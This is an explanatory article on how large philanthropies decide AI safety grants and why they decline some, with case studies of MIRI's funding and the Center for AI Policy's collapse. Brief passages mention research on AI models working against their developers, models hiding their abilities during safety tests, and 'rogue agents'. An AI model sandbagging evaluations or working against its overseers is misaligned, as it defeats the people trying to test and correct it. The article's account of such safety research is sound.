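# Why large philanthropies decline to fund particular AI safety organizations

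## The large funders and how they decide on a grant

AI safety organizations are research groups, charities and campaigns that try to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, from misuse by criminals to systems that escape their developers' control. Some do technical research. Redwood Research, for example, studies how a developer could use an AI model safely even if the model were working against it. Others work on policy by drafting rules for AI companies or advising governments. Some, such as the mentoring program MATS, recruit and train newcomers, which is known as field-building. Advocacy groups lobby legislators and campaign for public support. Most of these organizations have little to sell and depend on grants, and by far the largest share of the grant money has come from the fortune of one married couple.

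### Who has the money

The couple are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and later of the software company Asana. They give through a foundation, Good Ventures, which has described itself as having no full-time staff and accepting no unsolicited requests for money. It relies on two outside organizations to find grants: GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective charities in global health, and Coefficient Giving, which covers causes ranging from farm animals to AI. In 2023 Good Ventures paid for $575 million of grants that Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) had recommended, and spent only about $4 million on other interests of its own.

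Coefficient Giving started as GiveWell Labs, a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures, then became Open Philanthropy and separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It had made its first AI safety grants in 2015. It took its current name on November 18, 2025, when it announced that it had outgrown its role as adviser to one main donor and would turn its programs into funds that any large donor could join (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

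Good Ventures and its adviser, Coefficient Giving, are legally separate, but the donors also sit on the board of the company that employs the adviser's grantmaking staff. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists four managers on that board: Tuna (the chair), Moskovitz, GiveWell co-founder Elie Hassenfeld, and the chief executive, Alexander Berger.

The sums have grown very fast. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The figure usually given for 2026 is $2 billion, which comes from Smith's interview with Berger, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). About half of that is a single $1 billion allocation to GiveWell's recommended charities, which Coefficient Giving describes as a one-off surge in *Increasing Our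 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update from September 2026, has the best figures on how much of this goes to AI safety. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, about a third of that year's giving. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures are not quite consistent. A billion for GiveWell's charities, over a billion for AI and more than $150 million for biosecurity already come to more than $2 billion, without counting farm animals or housing. The mismatch is probably partly because commitments can run for several years (a recent $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI covers three), so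 money committed in 2026 need not be paid out that year.

The other funders are much smaller, at least for now. The estimates below come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest whose numbers are often best guesses from public information. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the organization's own because it adds up the public grants of two whole funds.

| Funder | Source of the money | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
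|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Good Ventures | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Major donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Donations | $3 million | Closing |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is more interested than most donors in restricting AI outright, through measures such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. His Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses grants through an unusual method called the S-process. Several evaluators each rank the applicants. The funders then decide how much to trust each evaluator, and an algorithm works out which funder pays for what. If two funders want the same project, they split the cost according to how much each is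 giving away. An applicant therefore needs to persuade only an evaluator whom some funder trusts, rather than a committee.

Longview Philanthropy's methods are closer to Coefficient Giving's. Its staff draw up a longlist, investigate in two rounds, and recommend a grant to their donors only if at least two staff members think it exceptional, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*. The written recommendation must include the best case against the grant. Longview also runs funds that it can spend at its discretion. One of them, described in Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, paid out $11.1 million to 18 organizations between December 2024 and September 2025.

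The Long-Term Future Fund served the smallest applicants. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that it made more than 820 grants from 2017 onward, totaling just under $35 million. The average grant was a little over $40,000. The fund's managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has started with about $1 million and expects most of its grants to stay under $150,000.

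Some money also comes from the AI companies themselves. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, though most of that will go to causes other than AI safety. Its first big round, which Fortune (2026) put at $40.5 million, went to community nonprofits for things like AI literacy. The foundation has since set up a program that covers independent testing of AI models and research on making them safer. Anthropic's founders and employees may eventually matter more than any of these funders, including as a source of replacement money, but they are hard to describe as a funder. Berger told Smith that nobody can predict what they will do, because they are separate individuals.

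### The path of an application

Suppose five researchers want $800,000 from Good Ventures to start a lab that checks whether AI models hide their abilities during safety tests. To get it, they have to go through Coefficient Giving.

The five researchers first need to get a funder's attention. Program staff, the employees who find and investigate grants, identify most grantees themselves, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. Teams occasionally issue open calls, as the technical safety team did in early 2025, with a list of the research directions it wanted and at least $40 million to spend. If no call covers the researchers' idea and no one on the program staff has heard of them, they are *never invited* to apply and get no decision. This may well be the most common form of refusal, but it can't be counted because there is no application.

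If a program officer likes an applicant's idea after a first conversation, the officer writes a short note to a manager or another senior colleague. Coefficient Giving calls this stage "strong interest". It is meant to spare applicants a lot of work on a grant that senior staff would never approve. Some applications skip this stage, including many that arrive through open calls. Some senior staff also have a small pool for "discretionary" grants, which they can recommend without the standard approval.

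The investigation comes next. It usually lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicants' time, though large or complicated grants take four to six months. The officer asks what the lab would do, what could go wrong, and what it would do with more or less money than it requested. Around 2016, when Open Philanthropy first described its process, investigators also asked whether somebody else was likely to pay, and sometimes offered only part of the sum, hoping other funders would contribute.

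If the officer still likes the lab, a longer write-up goes to the manager and senior leadership for conditional approval, which often takes a week or two. Approval used to involve more people, but by September 2026 a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. As an example of how quickly it could now move, Coefficient Giving said it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

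At any point up to here, the lab can be *rejected by staff* because its idea is weak or falls below the funding bar, the minimum expected benefit per dollar required of a grant. According to the same update, Coefficient Giving also expected to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets.

Staff may also decide at this stage that the lab deserves the money but not recommend a grant because the donor would refuse. A recommendation is a formal proposal that a donor make a grant, and there is little sense in preparing one that is bound to fail. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy wrote that its donors had "different preferences and limitations for their giving", and that the spread of its grants across causes clearly reflected less closely than before what its leaders would recommend if nothing constrained them. This does not show how often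 staff drop a particular AI safety grant for this reason, but since outsiders cannot distinguish such a case from a rejection on the merits, the lack of a recommendation is poor evidence of what the staff thought.

If the lab gets its recommendation, the recommendation goes to whichever body will pay, which may be the Good Ventures Foundation, Coefficient Giving's own public charity, or an outside charity that holds money on behalf of donors. That body does its legal checks and makes the final decision. It can still refuse the grant, but this almost never happens so late. Coefficient Giving reports that over 99.5 percent of conditionally approved grants have been paid, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone.

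It would be easy to read too much into that number. It covers only grants that had already survived every earlier stage, and a donor who objects has plenty of chances to do so before then. Around 2016 an investigator could not recommend any grant without sign-off from Tuna herself, as well as from Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the organization. So the 99.5 percent tells applicants that a conditional approval is nearly as good as money. It says very little about how often donors and staff disagree. (How authority has moved between them over the years is a longer story.)

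A donor that declines an application may *refer it elsewhere*, and another donor with different preferences might still fund it. The practice dates back to GiveWell Labs, when Good Ventures made the final decision on joint grants and GiveWell said it might approach other donors if the two disagreed about an important one. Funders now make referrals regularly. In 2024 Open Philanthropy made recommendations to dozens of other donors for grants worth tens of millions of dollars. Smaller funds refer applications too. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that when the Long-Term Future Fund closed, its managers referred nearly all the applications whose applicants had agreed to it.

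Payment is quick by institutional standards. In 2024 the median wait after approval was 22 days for individuals and American nonprofits outside universities, 50 days for American universities, and 76 days for foreign universities. After payment, the investigator usually checks in about every six months.

The lab's position is not entirely secure, because the grant has an end date. As that date approaches, the funder's staff investigate the lab again, with more attention to what it has achieved. The funder may then decline to renew the grant, which is often worse for an organization with salaries to pay than never having had it. The funder may refuse because of the lab's work, or only because it has found better uses for the money.

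Finally, a lab can lose its funding through an *exit*, a funder's decision to stop funding a whole area or kind of work regardless of each grantee's merits. Good Ventures made several exits in 2024. A grantee in an abandoned area cannot win back the funding by writing a better proposal, and the program officer who knows its work best may have no say in the decision.

### Why one refusal can weigh so much

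Coefficient Giving accounted for roughly 70 percent of the 2025 funding from the eleven funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, though the bulletin counts some grants twice. A rejection from it therefore matters more than it would in a field with twenty funders of similar size. In November 2025 it gave Redwood Research a single grant of about $36.6 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its grantees that year. If Coefficient Giving had declined, Tallinn could not have filled the gap without dropping all his other grantees.

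Small projects have an easier time finding funding. Somebody who needs $50,000 has had several funders to apply to, any one of which could pay the whole amount. As an organization hires more staff, fewer funders can afford to keep it going, until there may be only one.

In the bulletin's forecasts for 2026, Coefficient Giving's share falls to about 55 percent, mainly because of Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. That is a real change, if the money arrives. But separate funders sometimes draw on the same donor's money. An organization that Good Ventures has turned down might naturally turn to Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses Tallinn's S-process and planned to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, is also one of the donors to that round.

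## Cost-effectiveness, staff time and fit

A large philanthropy may decline a grant because the work promises too little for the money, because its staff doubt the research or the team, or because the grant is too small to justify an investigation. It may also have higher priorities, or another funder may suit the applicant better. Most refusals probably happen for reasons like these and have little to do with politics, reputation or the donors' convictions.

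In November 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, explained in general terms why his team declined the vast majority of the opportunities it came across. He wrote that most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. "Very often" the team thought something was good or important but wasn't the right team or organization to fund it, or had other priorities that quarter. Some policy groups outside the United States, for example, are better off with local funders, and other organizations may prefer a funder with no connections to AI companies or to particular grantees. Muehlhauser's team referred proposals to other donors, who declined most of them too.

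Muehlhauser gave no numbers, and he was answering critics of his own organization. "Not the right organization to fund it" can mean either that the staff lack the expertise or that the donor doesn't want to be involved. In the same discussion, he confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center AI policy advocacy, which is a controversial reason. His statement is good evidence that outsiders can't infer much from a refusal, but weaker evidence about how many refusals have mundane reasons.

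### Where the funding bar comes from

In theory, a funder could estimate the benefit per dollar of every grant it might ever make, rank the grants, and pay for them in order until the money ran out. The last grant it could afford would set the funding bar. In much of its giving outside AI, Open Philanthropy used a "100x bar", which meant roughly that a dollar had to do a hundred times as much good as it would in the hands of a typical American. Muehlhauser wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that the organization had not settled on a threshold for AI.

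Open Philanthropy worked backwards from its budget, a method Holden Karnofsky explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023). In late 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed, taking another large funder with it, and shares in Facebook's parent company, Meta, had fallen. Open Philanthropy paused most new "longtermist" grants (those meant to improve the long-run future), a category that included its AI safety grants.

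Each team leader then ranked the team's grants from the previous 18 months, using rough estimates and intuition. Karnofsky merged the rankings into one list and added some grants by the FTX funders. He and his colleagues sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, since the first million dollars may do a project much more good than the second. They also estimated how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. At a 5 percent real return, spending about 8 percent of the starting capital each year would exhaust it in 20 years, and spending about 5.5 percent would exhaust it in 50.

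Finally, they divided the list into tiers and looked for a cutoff that gave a reasonable rate of spending. They decided to fund everything in the top four tiers. A fifth-tier grant could be funded only under certain conditions, including that it wouldn't take long to investigate.

About 40 percent of the money from those 18 months had gone to grants in the top four tiers, and about 70 percent to grants in the top five. Karnofsky's best single guess was that 55 percent of the money would have passed the new bar. By that estimate, close to half had gone to work that would now fail, although the work had not changed. He said these had not been bad grants. An organization that lost its funding in 2023 may have lost it because the stock market fell.

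*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) showed the same effect from a donor's point of view. It listed invented but realistic projects that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) would support at different levels of income. With only $100,000 for six months, the fund would still have spent $40,000 on a four-month fellowship for a vital senior contractor at a leading research institution. With more money, it could also support lower-ranked projects.

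The bar applies to expected benefit, so a chance of doing harm counts against a grant. In an example from Muehlhauser's post on governance grants, a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing. On average it produces 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the chance of achieving nothing is instead 40 percent, and there is a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20 units and the cost doubles to $50,000 each. That may be enough to lead a funder to decline the grant, even though it is still twice as likely to do good as harm.

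Muehlhauser ran into this problem more often in AI governance than in technical research. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

### Why a good small grant can fail

Money is only part of what a grant costs a funder. Staff have to investigate it, and they could have spent that time on something else. There may also be non-financial costs, such as public criticism or lost political influence. (How these arise is a later subject.) A simple rule shows how such costs affect a decision. It is an illustration, not any funder's actual formula:

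Fund the grant if (expected benefit − staff time − non-financial cost) ÷ grant size > funding bar.

Everything here is in dollars, and the bar is 1.

| Grant size | Expected benefit | Staff time | Non-financial cost | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $300,000 | $60,000 | None | 1.2 | Passes |
| $200,000 | $300,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | 0.7 | Fails |
| $5 million | $6 million | $60,000 | $100,000 | 1.17 | Passes |

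The small grant does more good per dollar than the large one ($1.50 against $1.20), but it still fails because the $160,000 of other costs equals 80% of a $200,000 grant and only about 3% of a $5 million one. With those costs, a project that does as much good per dollar as the small one would need a grant of more than $320,000 to pass.

The large grant's advantage depends on the non-financial cost staying fixed as grants get larger. That cost may rise, because a donor who gives $5 million is more closely tied to the grantee than one who gives $200,000. If it were always half the size of the grant, as it is in the second row, the $5 million grant would score about 0.69 and fail too.

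A donor whom nobody would criticize for the $200,000 grant has no reason to subtract the $100,000, so the project's score for them is 1.2. If they also know the team well enough to skip the investigation, the score is 1.5. In either case they should fund the project, even if they agree with the first funder about how good the work is and have the same bar. They shouldn't treat the first funder's refusal as a verdict on the project.

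However, every donor should subtract some harms from a grant's expected benefit. For example, a grantee whose behavior turns legislators against AI safety in general harms the cause no matter who funds the grantee.

Funders consider staff time and grant size. Coefficient Giving counted the time of evaluators and collaborators when judging cost-effectiveness in its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026. A first grant was typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Coefficient Giving preferred that other funders cover anything under $200,000 a year, but applicants they had rejected could still apply. The Long-Term Future Fund made grants in roughly that lower range, from $5,000 to $200,000, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

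### What funders say they look for

The governance call listed six criteria. The first three mattered most at the initial stage, when applicants submitted only a short expression of interest:

- a plausible account of how the project would make an AI catastrophe less likely or less severe
- a record of managing similar work, or other evidence of promise
- good strategic judgment, including the ability to decide well under uncertainty
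- awareness of the main ways in which the project could fail or do harm
- a reasonable budget for what the project would achieve
- a suitable scale

Coefficient Giving also set a higher standard for general support, which an organization can spend as it likes, than for a grant tied to one project. It expected organizations seeking general support to continue the kind of work they had already done well. For example, a group with a good research record that wanted to move into training would have done better to request money for the training program alone. New organizations with several broad aims were mostly out of scope.

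Coefficient Giving ended this call because it wanted more of its staff to look for important gaps themselves and fewer to read applications. It said it was pleased with the applications it had funded, and it expected its governance giving to grow in 2026, but a good proposal that arrived a month late had no governance call to apply to.

Coefficient Giving's newer call, Project Tailwind, is for people who want to found AI safety organizations or greatly expand them. Grants run from $200,000 for developing an idea to $200 million or more. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists what it wants in founders: ambition, speed, ruthless prioritization and the ability to build a team. Applicants must also explain convincingly how they would reduce the risk of catastrophe. An automatic filter removes submissions that aren't directly about catastrophic risks from AI or that appear to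 be AI-generated. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress", so a rejection probably has more to do with doubts about the team or the plan than with a shortage of money.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a smaller funder, supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. Its *Assessment Criteria* include impact, feasibility and neglectedness, which depends on how likely somebody else is to do very similar work soon anyway. An important, well-designed project with a capable team can therefore be turned down because a company has a commercial reason to do the same work.

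Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund have publicly described their most common reasons for rejecting applications. Many of the rejected applications had little to do with the fund's purpose. One manager gave the example of a local charity that helps people recycle, and suspected that such applicants sent the same proposal to many funders. Among the other rejections, another manager said, the most common problem was that the project wouldn't be valuable enough even if it went well, followed by doubts about whether the applicant could carry it out.

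The same manager was more lenient with newcomers testing whether they were suited to AI safety research. If one turned out to be good, a small grant might have led to a whole career of useful work, which is a sensible reason to fund a beginner and refuse an established researcher with a better proposal.

### How Open Philanthropy judged MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, was among the first organizations to warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Open Philanthropy, one of MIRI's funders, was unusually frank about its doubts about MIRI's research in a 2016 assessment.

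At the time, MIRI worked mainly on theoretical questions about how a highly reliable reasoning system would work, such as how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, preferably by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher might contribute. Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, reviewed the four written papers, with two advisers reading each one. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. MIRI presented the fifth result, which was still confidential, in person. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The staff and advisers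 then met for a day to discuss it all.

With one notable exception, the reviewers thought the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to one to three years' work by an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student". They generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was studying would be crucial to making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems.

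The staff also had reservations because MIRI's researchers had little practical experience of machine learning and the organization's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers reluctant to engage with the subject.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. The prediction came true, but because MIRI expected the same reaction in either case, the reaction doesn't show whether the reviewers missed something.

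The staff recommended $500,000 for one year instead of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. The smaller grant was still the largest MIRI had received (MIRI, 2016). The staff were unsure of their judgment because so few people were qualified to assess the work. They also valued MIRI's early role in describing the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, and felt they owed it something for the time it had spent on the review. Dewey explained his doubts about the research at greater length in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017).

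In 2016 the staff warned that they were unlikely to keep renewing the grant for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research, but the grants then grew quickly.

| Award date | General support | Period |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500, including an addition in November | Two years |
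| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years |

According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the 2017 increase was largely due to a very positive review by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. The review covered "logical induction", MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The staff also worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI, because they had made several other grants in the field. On balance, their advisers' opinions still left them skeptical of MIRI's research, but they now aimed to pay about half of its budget.

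A committee of staff and outside advisers set the size of the next two grants by averaging its members' votes on how to divide a fixed budget among several organizations. Open Philanthropy had never found MIRI's core research convincing, and both *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* and its page for the 2020 grant say that its view of the pros and cons was similar to before. But together with the rest of the 2019 money, the 2020 grant gave MIRI $4.38 million a year (MIRI 2020), roughly 60 percent of its expected budget and nearly nine times the 2016 rate.

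Little in these reviews applies to MIRI today. Around 2022 it turned from technical research to warning the public about the race to build superintelligent AI (MIRI, 2025). In early 2026 it received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, more than any of the Open Philanthropy grants. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) thanks Moskovitz by name and doesn't mention Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, so the gift is no evidence that program staff have changed their minds about the research.

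### Is it just taste?

A rejected applicant might reasonably suspect that a numerical bar built on staff guesses is only a matter of taste, and the suspicion is partly right. Karnofsky could say little publicly about where the bar was, because he had defined it by comparison with particular grants that his staff knew and outsiders didn't. Several grantees replied that they would be happy to have their tiers published. In MIRI's case, the staff had a lot of room for taste, because after months of work and more than a dozen reviews they thought they could defend any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

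Public agencies often limit this discretion with a written scoring system. A housing charity might earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Evaluators can still favor a project they like, but only by misstating the facts.

The best reply is that averted catastrophes are harder to count than apartments. Karnofsky had tried formal estimates of value per dollar and had seen others try, but none produced recommendations he trusted enough to overrule his informal judgment. A points system for AI safety would also still depend on judgment, because somebody would have to decide how many points a research paper deserves compared with a meeting in Congress.

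Open Philanthropy also made some effort to limit the influence of individual taste. It hired outside reviewers for MIRI and hoped the voting committee would make its decisions "less idiosyncratic". *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* acknowledges that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply Open Philanthropy had investigated. But Open Philanthropy disbanded the committee in February 2022, and one person's taste has more influence now that a typical grant needs so few approvals.

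The reply is a sound objection to precise scores, but it doesn't rule out having staff write down rough weights for their criteria and explain when they depart from them. That would at least make their preferences visible.

Taste matters for projects near the funding bar, though it can't matter much for the recycling charity, which would fail under almost any system. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a lightly fictionalized list of projects that the Long-Term Future Fund had narrowly accepted or rejected in 2024, includes a six-month stipend for someone to continue independent safety research. Reasonable people could disagree about a case like that. If there were several funders of similar size, their different tastes would partly cancel out. When one funder supplies most of the money, a preference that its staff share can shape the whole field, and critics say that the staff's preference for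 research over lobbying has done so.

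## Disagreement over research, lobbying and public campaigning

A funder can share an applicant's goal and still think its approach is wrong. Every organization has a theory of change, an account of how its work will lead to a safer world. A policy research group expects officials to use its ideas. Lobbyists expect legislators to pass a bill if enough people explain it to them, and public campaigners expect politicians to act once voters are worried. A funder who doubts one of those steps has a reason to refuse the grant, however good the staff are.

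Suppose a modest AI bill would cut the risk of catastrophe by one unit, and a lobbying group raises its chance of passing by 2 percentage points. The group's expected benefit is 0.02 units. A second group is pushing an ambitious bill that would cut the risk by 20 units but is much less likely to pass. The second group's expected benefit is 0.04 units if it raises the bill's chances by 0.2 percentage points, but only 0.01 units if it raises them by 0.05 points. Nobody can measure such small differences, so two sensible funders could easily rank the groups in opposite orders.

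The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a lobbying group in Washington, ran out of money in 2025. At least one major donor seems to have assessed it roughly by asking how much good its favored laws would do if they passed, and how close they had come to passing.

### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP launched in June 2023 to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* says its first money came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, and that it would be explicit with policymakers about the risk of extinction. It was a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that can lobby much more than an ordinary charity, but whose donors can't deduct their gifts from their taxes.

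CAIP's main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act. It would have required developers of the most advanced AI systems to undergo private audits, and allowed a small government office to block a system if it found the audit inadequate. According to CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, the group held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. That is about 50 meetings a quarter, in a Congress with 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees. Three offices accepted the group's edits to their draft bills, according to Green-Lowe, but none of those bills passed.

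Green-Lowe thought a worldwide moratorium on AI development would probably protect people better than audits if governments could enact and enforce it, but congressional staffers responded to the idea with blank stares and soon ended the meeting. CAIP did not ask for this bolder policy because it saw no way to get it enacted, and some funders would turn down CAIP for much the same reason.

CAIP raised money easily at first. In 2024 several donors each gave a six-figure sum after a half-hour video call, and CAIP hired suitable people as fast as Green-Lowe could find them. It reached its full staff of ten in January 2025. Its funding then fell by more than half. It needed at least $1.6 million a year, but by May it had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly a month. It had ceased operations by the end of June.

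CAIP had unsuccessfully approached Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, the smaller funder Macroscopic Ventures, the funding platform Manifund, MIRI, the blogger Scott Alexander and the grantmaker JueYan Zhang. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported it earlier. Green-Lowe later described or published many of the answers he received.

| Funder | Reported answer |
|---|---|
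| Open Philanthropy | CAIP's added impact did not meet an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups |
| Longview | Its donors could not afford all the more promising opportunities in AI policy |
| Long-Term Future Fund | A form rejection in 2024; later, one manager worried that CAIP was blurring everyday AI failures with extinction |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | One evaluator had seen more excellent policy groups than there was room to fund |
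| Macroscopic Ventures | It had consulted advisers and decided against a grant |

Open Philanthropy's email was the most detailed. The staff praised CAIP's thinking on policy but doubted its "political aptitudes". They found its lobbying record better than they had expected, but still not strong enough. They also said money for 501(c)(4) groups was scarce because of "heightened sensitivities" and less favorable tax treatment. They did not reject lobbying as such. A Long-Term Future Fund manager who had once worked at CAIP came closest to doing so, telling Green-Lowe there was a general feeling that political advocacy was unpromising.

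Tristan Williams (2025), who worked on the group's policy team, gives a less flattering account in *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*. Williams at first thought funders were broadly opposed to advocacy, but people familiar with the funding persuaded him that CAIP's own mistakes had mattered more than he had believed. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and never settled on a clear direction. Two founding members left early, one of whom had become less hopeful about passing significant legislation within a few years and was "not excited about our team". Green-Lowe thinks funders gave far too much weight to the departure of his co-founder, Thomas Larsen.

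Williams had little to do with CAIP's fundraising, so he has no firsthand knowledge of what funders were thinking. But he had no obvious motive to exaggerate his own employer's faults, and he points out that several other advocacy groups have started without public signs of financial trouble. That makes it more likely that funders were rejecting CAIP in particular than lobbying in general.

### Too many researchers?

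Green-Lowe concluded that the problem went well beyond CAIP. In his seven-post series *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), he argued that funders pay for far too much policy research and far too little advocacy. In his view, AI companies take risks because competition rewards them for doing so, and knowledge alone won't change that. Congress could change it, but only if people keep pressing it to act. He therefore saw research as reducing the risk mainly by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates can use it.

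He compares the field to a building site. To illustrate with invented numbers, a surveyor who makes every carpenter 5 percent more productive adds the output of 50 carpenters on a site with 1,000, but only a tenth of a carpenter's output on a site with two. On the smaller site, the surveyor would contribute more by working as a carpenter.

Green-Lowe then used public websites and LinkedIn profiles to classify everyone he could find who worked on AI governance in the United States. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to one. He left out technical researchers and his own ten employees, who he expected would soon need other jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1 to one. He also calculated that even if every researcher spent a tenth of their time lobbying, and was half as effective per hour as a professional,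 there would still be almost three researchers for every advocate.

He did not publish his list, so outsiders can't easily check the borderline cases, but an error big enough to reverse the result seems unlikely. It is harder to say whether 3.6 is too high. The building-site argument assumes that researchers have already worked out which policies to pursue. Green-Lowe says they have, and describes eleven policies that researchers proposed but that nobody has drafted in detail or championed in politics. If he is wrong and it is still unclear which laws would help, extra advocates may only get a bad law passed sooner, and more research would be needed to work out what they should ask for.

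Publicly listed grants suggest that direct lobbying gets under 2 percent of all AI safety funding, including funding for technical research, though funders don't list every grant. A person familiar with the funding told Williams that advocacy more broadly probably gets 5 to 15 percent.

Green-Lowe attributes the imbalance to researchers choosing the grants. He looked up the careers of grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and found only one person who clearly had expertise in political advocacy. He counted that person as one expert, five borderline cases as half an expert each, and ten people with slight political experience as 15 percent each, for a total of five. A similar calculation gave 19 researchers, or 3.8 for every advocacy expert.

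His count of five advocates consists of one clear case and four made up of fractions assigned to borderline cases, so the ratio depends heavily on how he weighted them. With only the clear cases, it would be 15 to one. If every borderline case counted as a full advocate, it would be about 2.2 to one. Researchers outnumber advocates either way, but this doesn't show that staff backgrounds explain funding decisions, because a funder that already believed in research would naturally hire researchers. Funders also consult people with political experience, though Green-Lowe thinks many of these advisers are too junior.

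The funders may agree with part of his complaint. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after it turned down CAIP, and Williams finds Longview's later hiring round especially encouraging.

### The case for quiet work

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy has written that a lack of political will is the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, and that people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should say so loudly and repeatedly. But he thought argument could have only a limited effect while AI had caused few deaths and automated little of the economy.

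In his view, most concrete progress has come from dozens of people "toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples include the network of government AI safety institutes, AI companies' safety policies, American export controls on chips, and the draft code of practice for the European Union's AI Act.

These are substantial achievements, and CAIP had nothing comparable to show. But Muehlhauser chose the examples himself, and it is hard to know how much quiet work contributed to each. Some may not last, because a company can rewrite its own safety policy and a president can cancel a predecessor's order, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI. Green-Lowe concentrated on Congress because it very rarely repeals its own laws. He accepted that Congress also rarely passes laws, and that CAIP might have to wait years for a disaster or a mass movement to change that.

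Besides its staff's tastes, Open Philanthropy had another reason to prefer research, which was uncertainty. In November 2024 Muehlhauser wrote that the organization was very uncertain about how large the risks from AI were, which were the most worrying, when they might arrive and what would reduce them. Most of its money in the field had therefore gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge rather than advocating particular measures. Trained people and good data remain useful even if a funder changes its mind about policy, whereas a campaign for one bill is wasted if the bill turns out to be a mistake. CAIP's defenders reply that this approach makes sense only if there is plenty of time, and that a funder who thinks transformative AI could arrive within five years may have to back a policy before it feels ready.

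Funders also fear that bad advocacy closes doors. A failed research project usually wastes only money, but a clumsy lobbyist can make a legislator less willing to listen to the next one. Williams cites Benjamin Todd of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, who argues that ideas are very hard to retract once they are public, so the earliest advocates of a cause matter unusually much. A first meeting with a congressional office may be the riskiest of all. By Green-Lowe's estimate, an ordinary staffer has perhaps 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, and one bad meeting could use up the lot. (The related fear of making AI safety a partisan cause is a later subject.)

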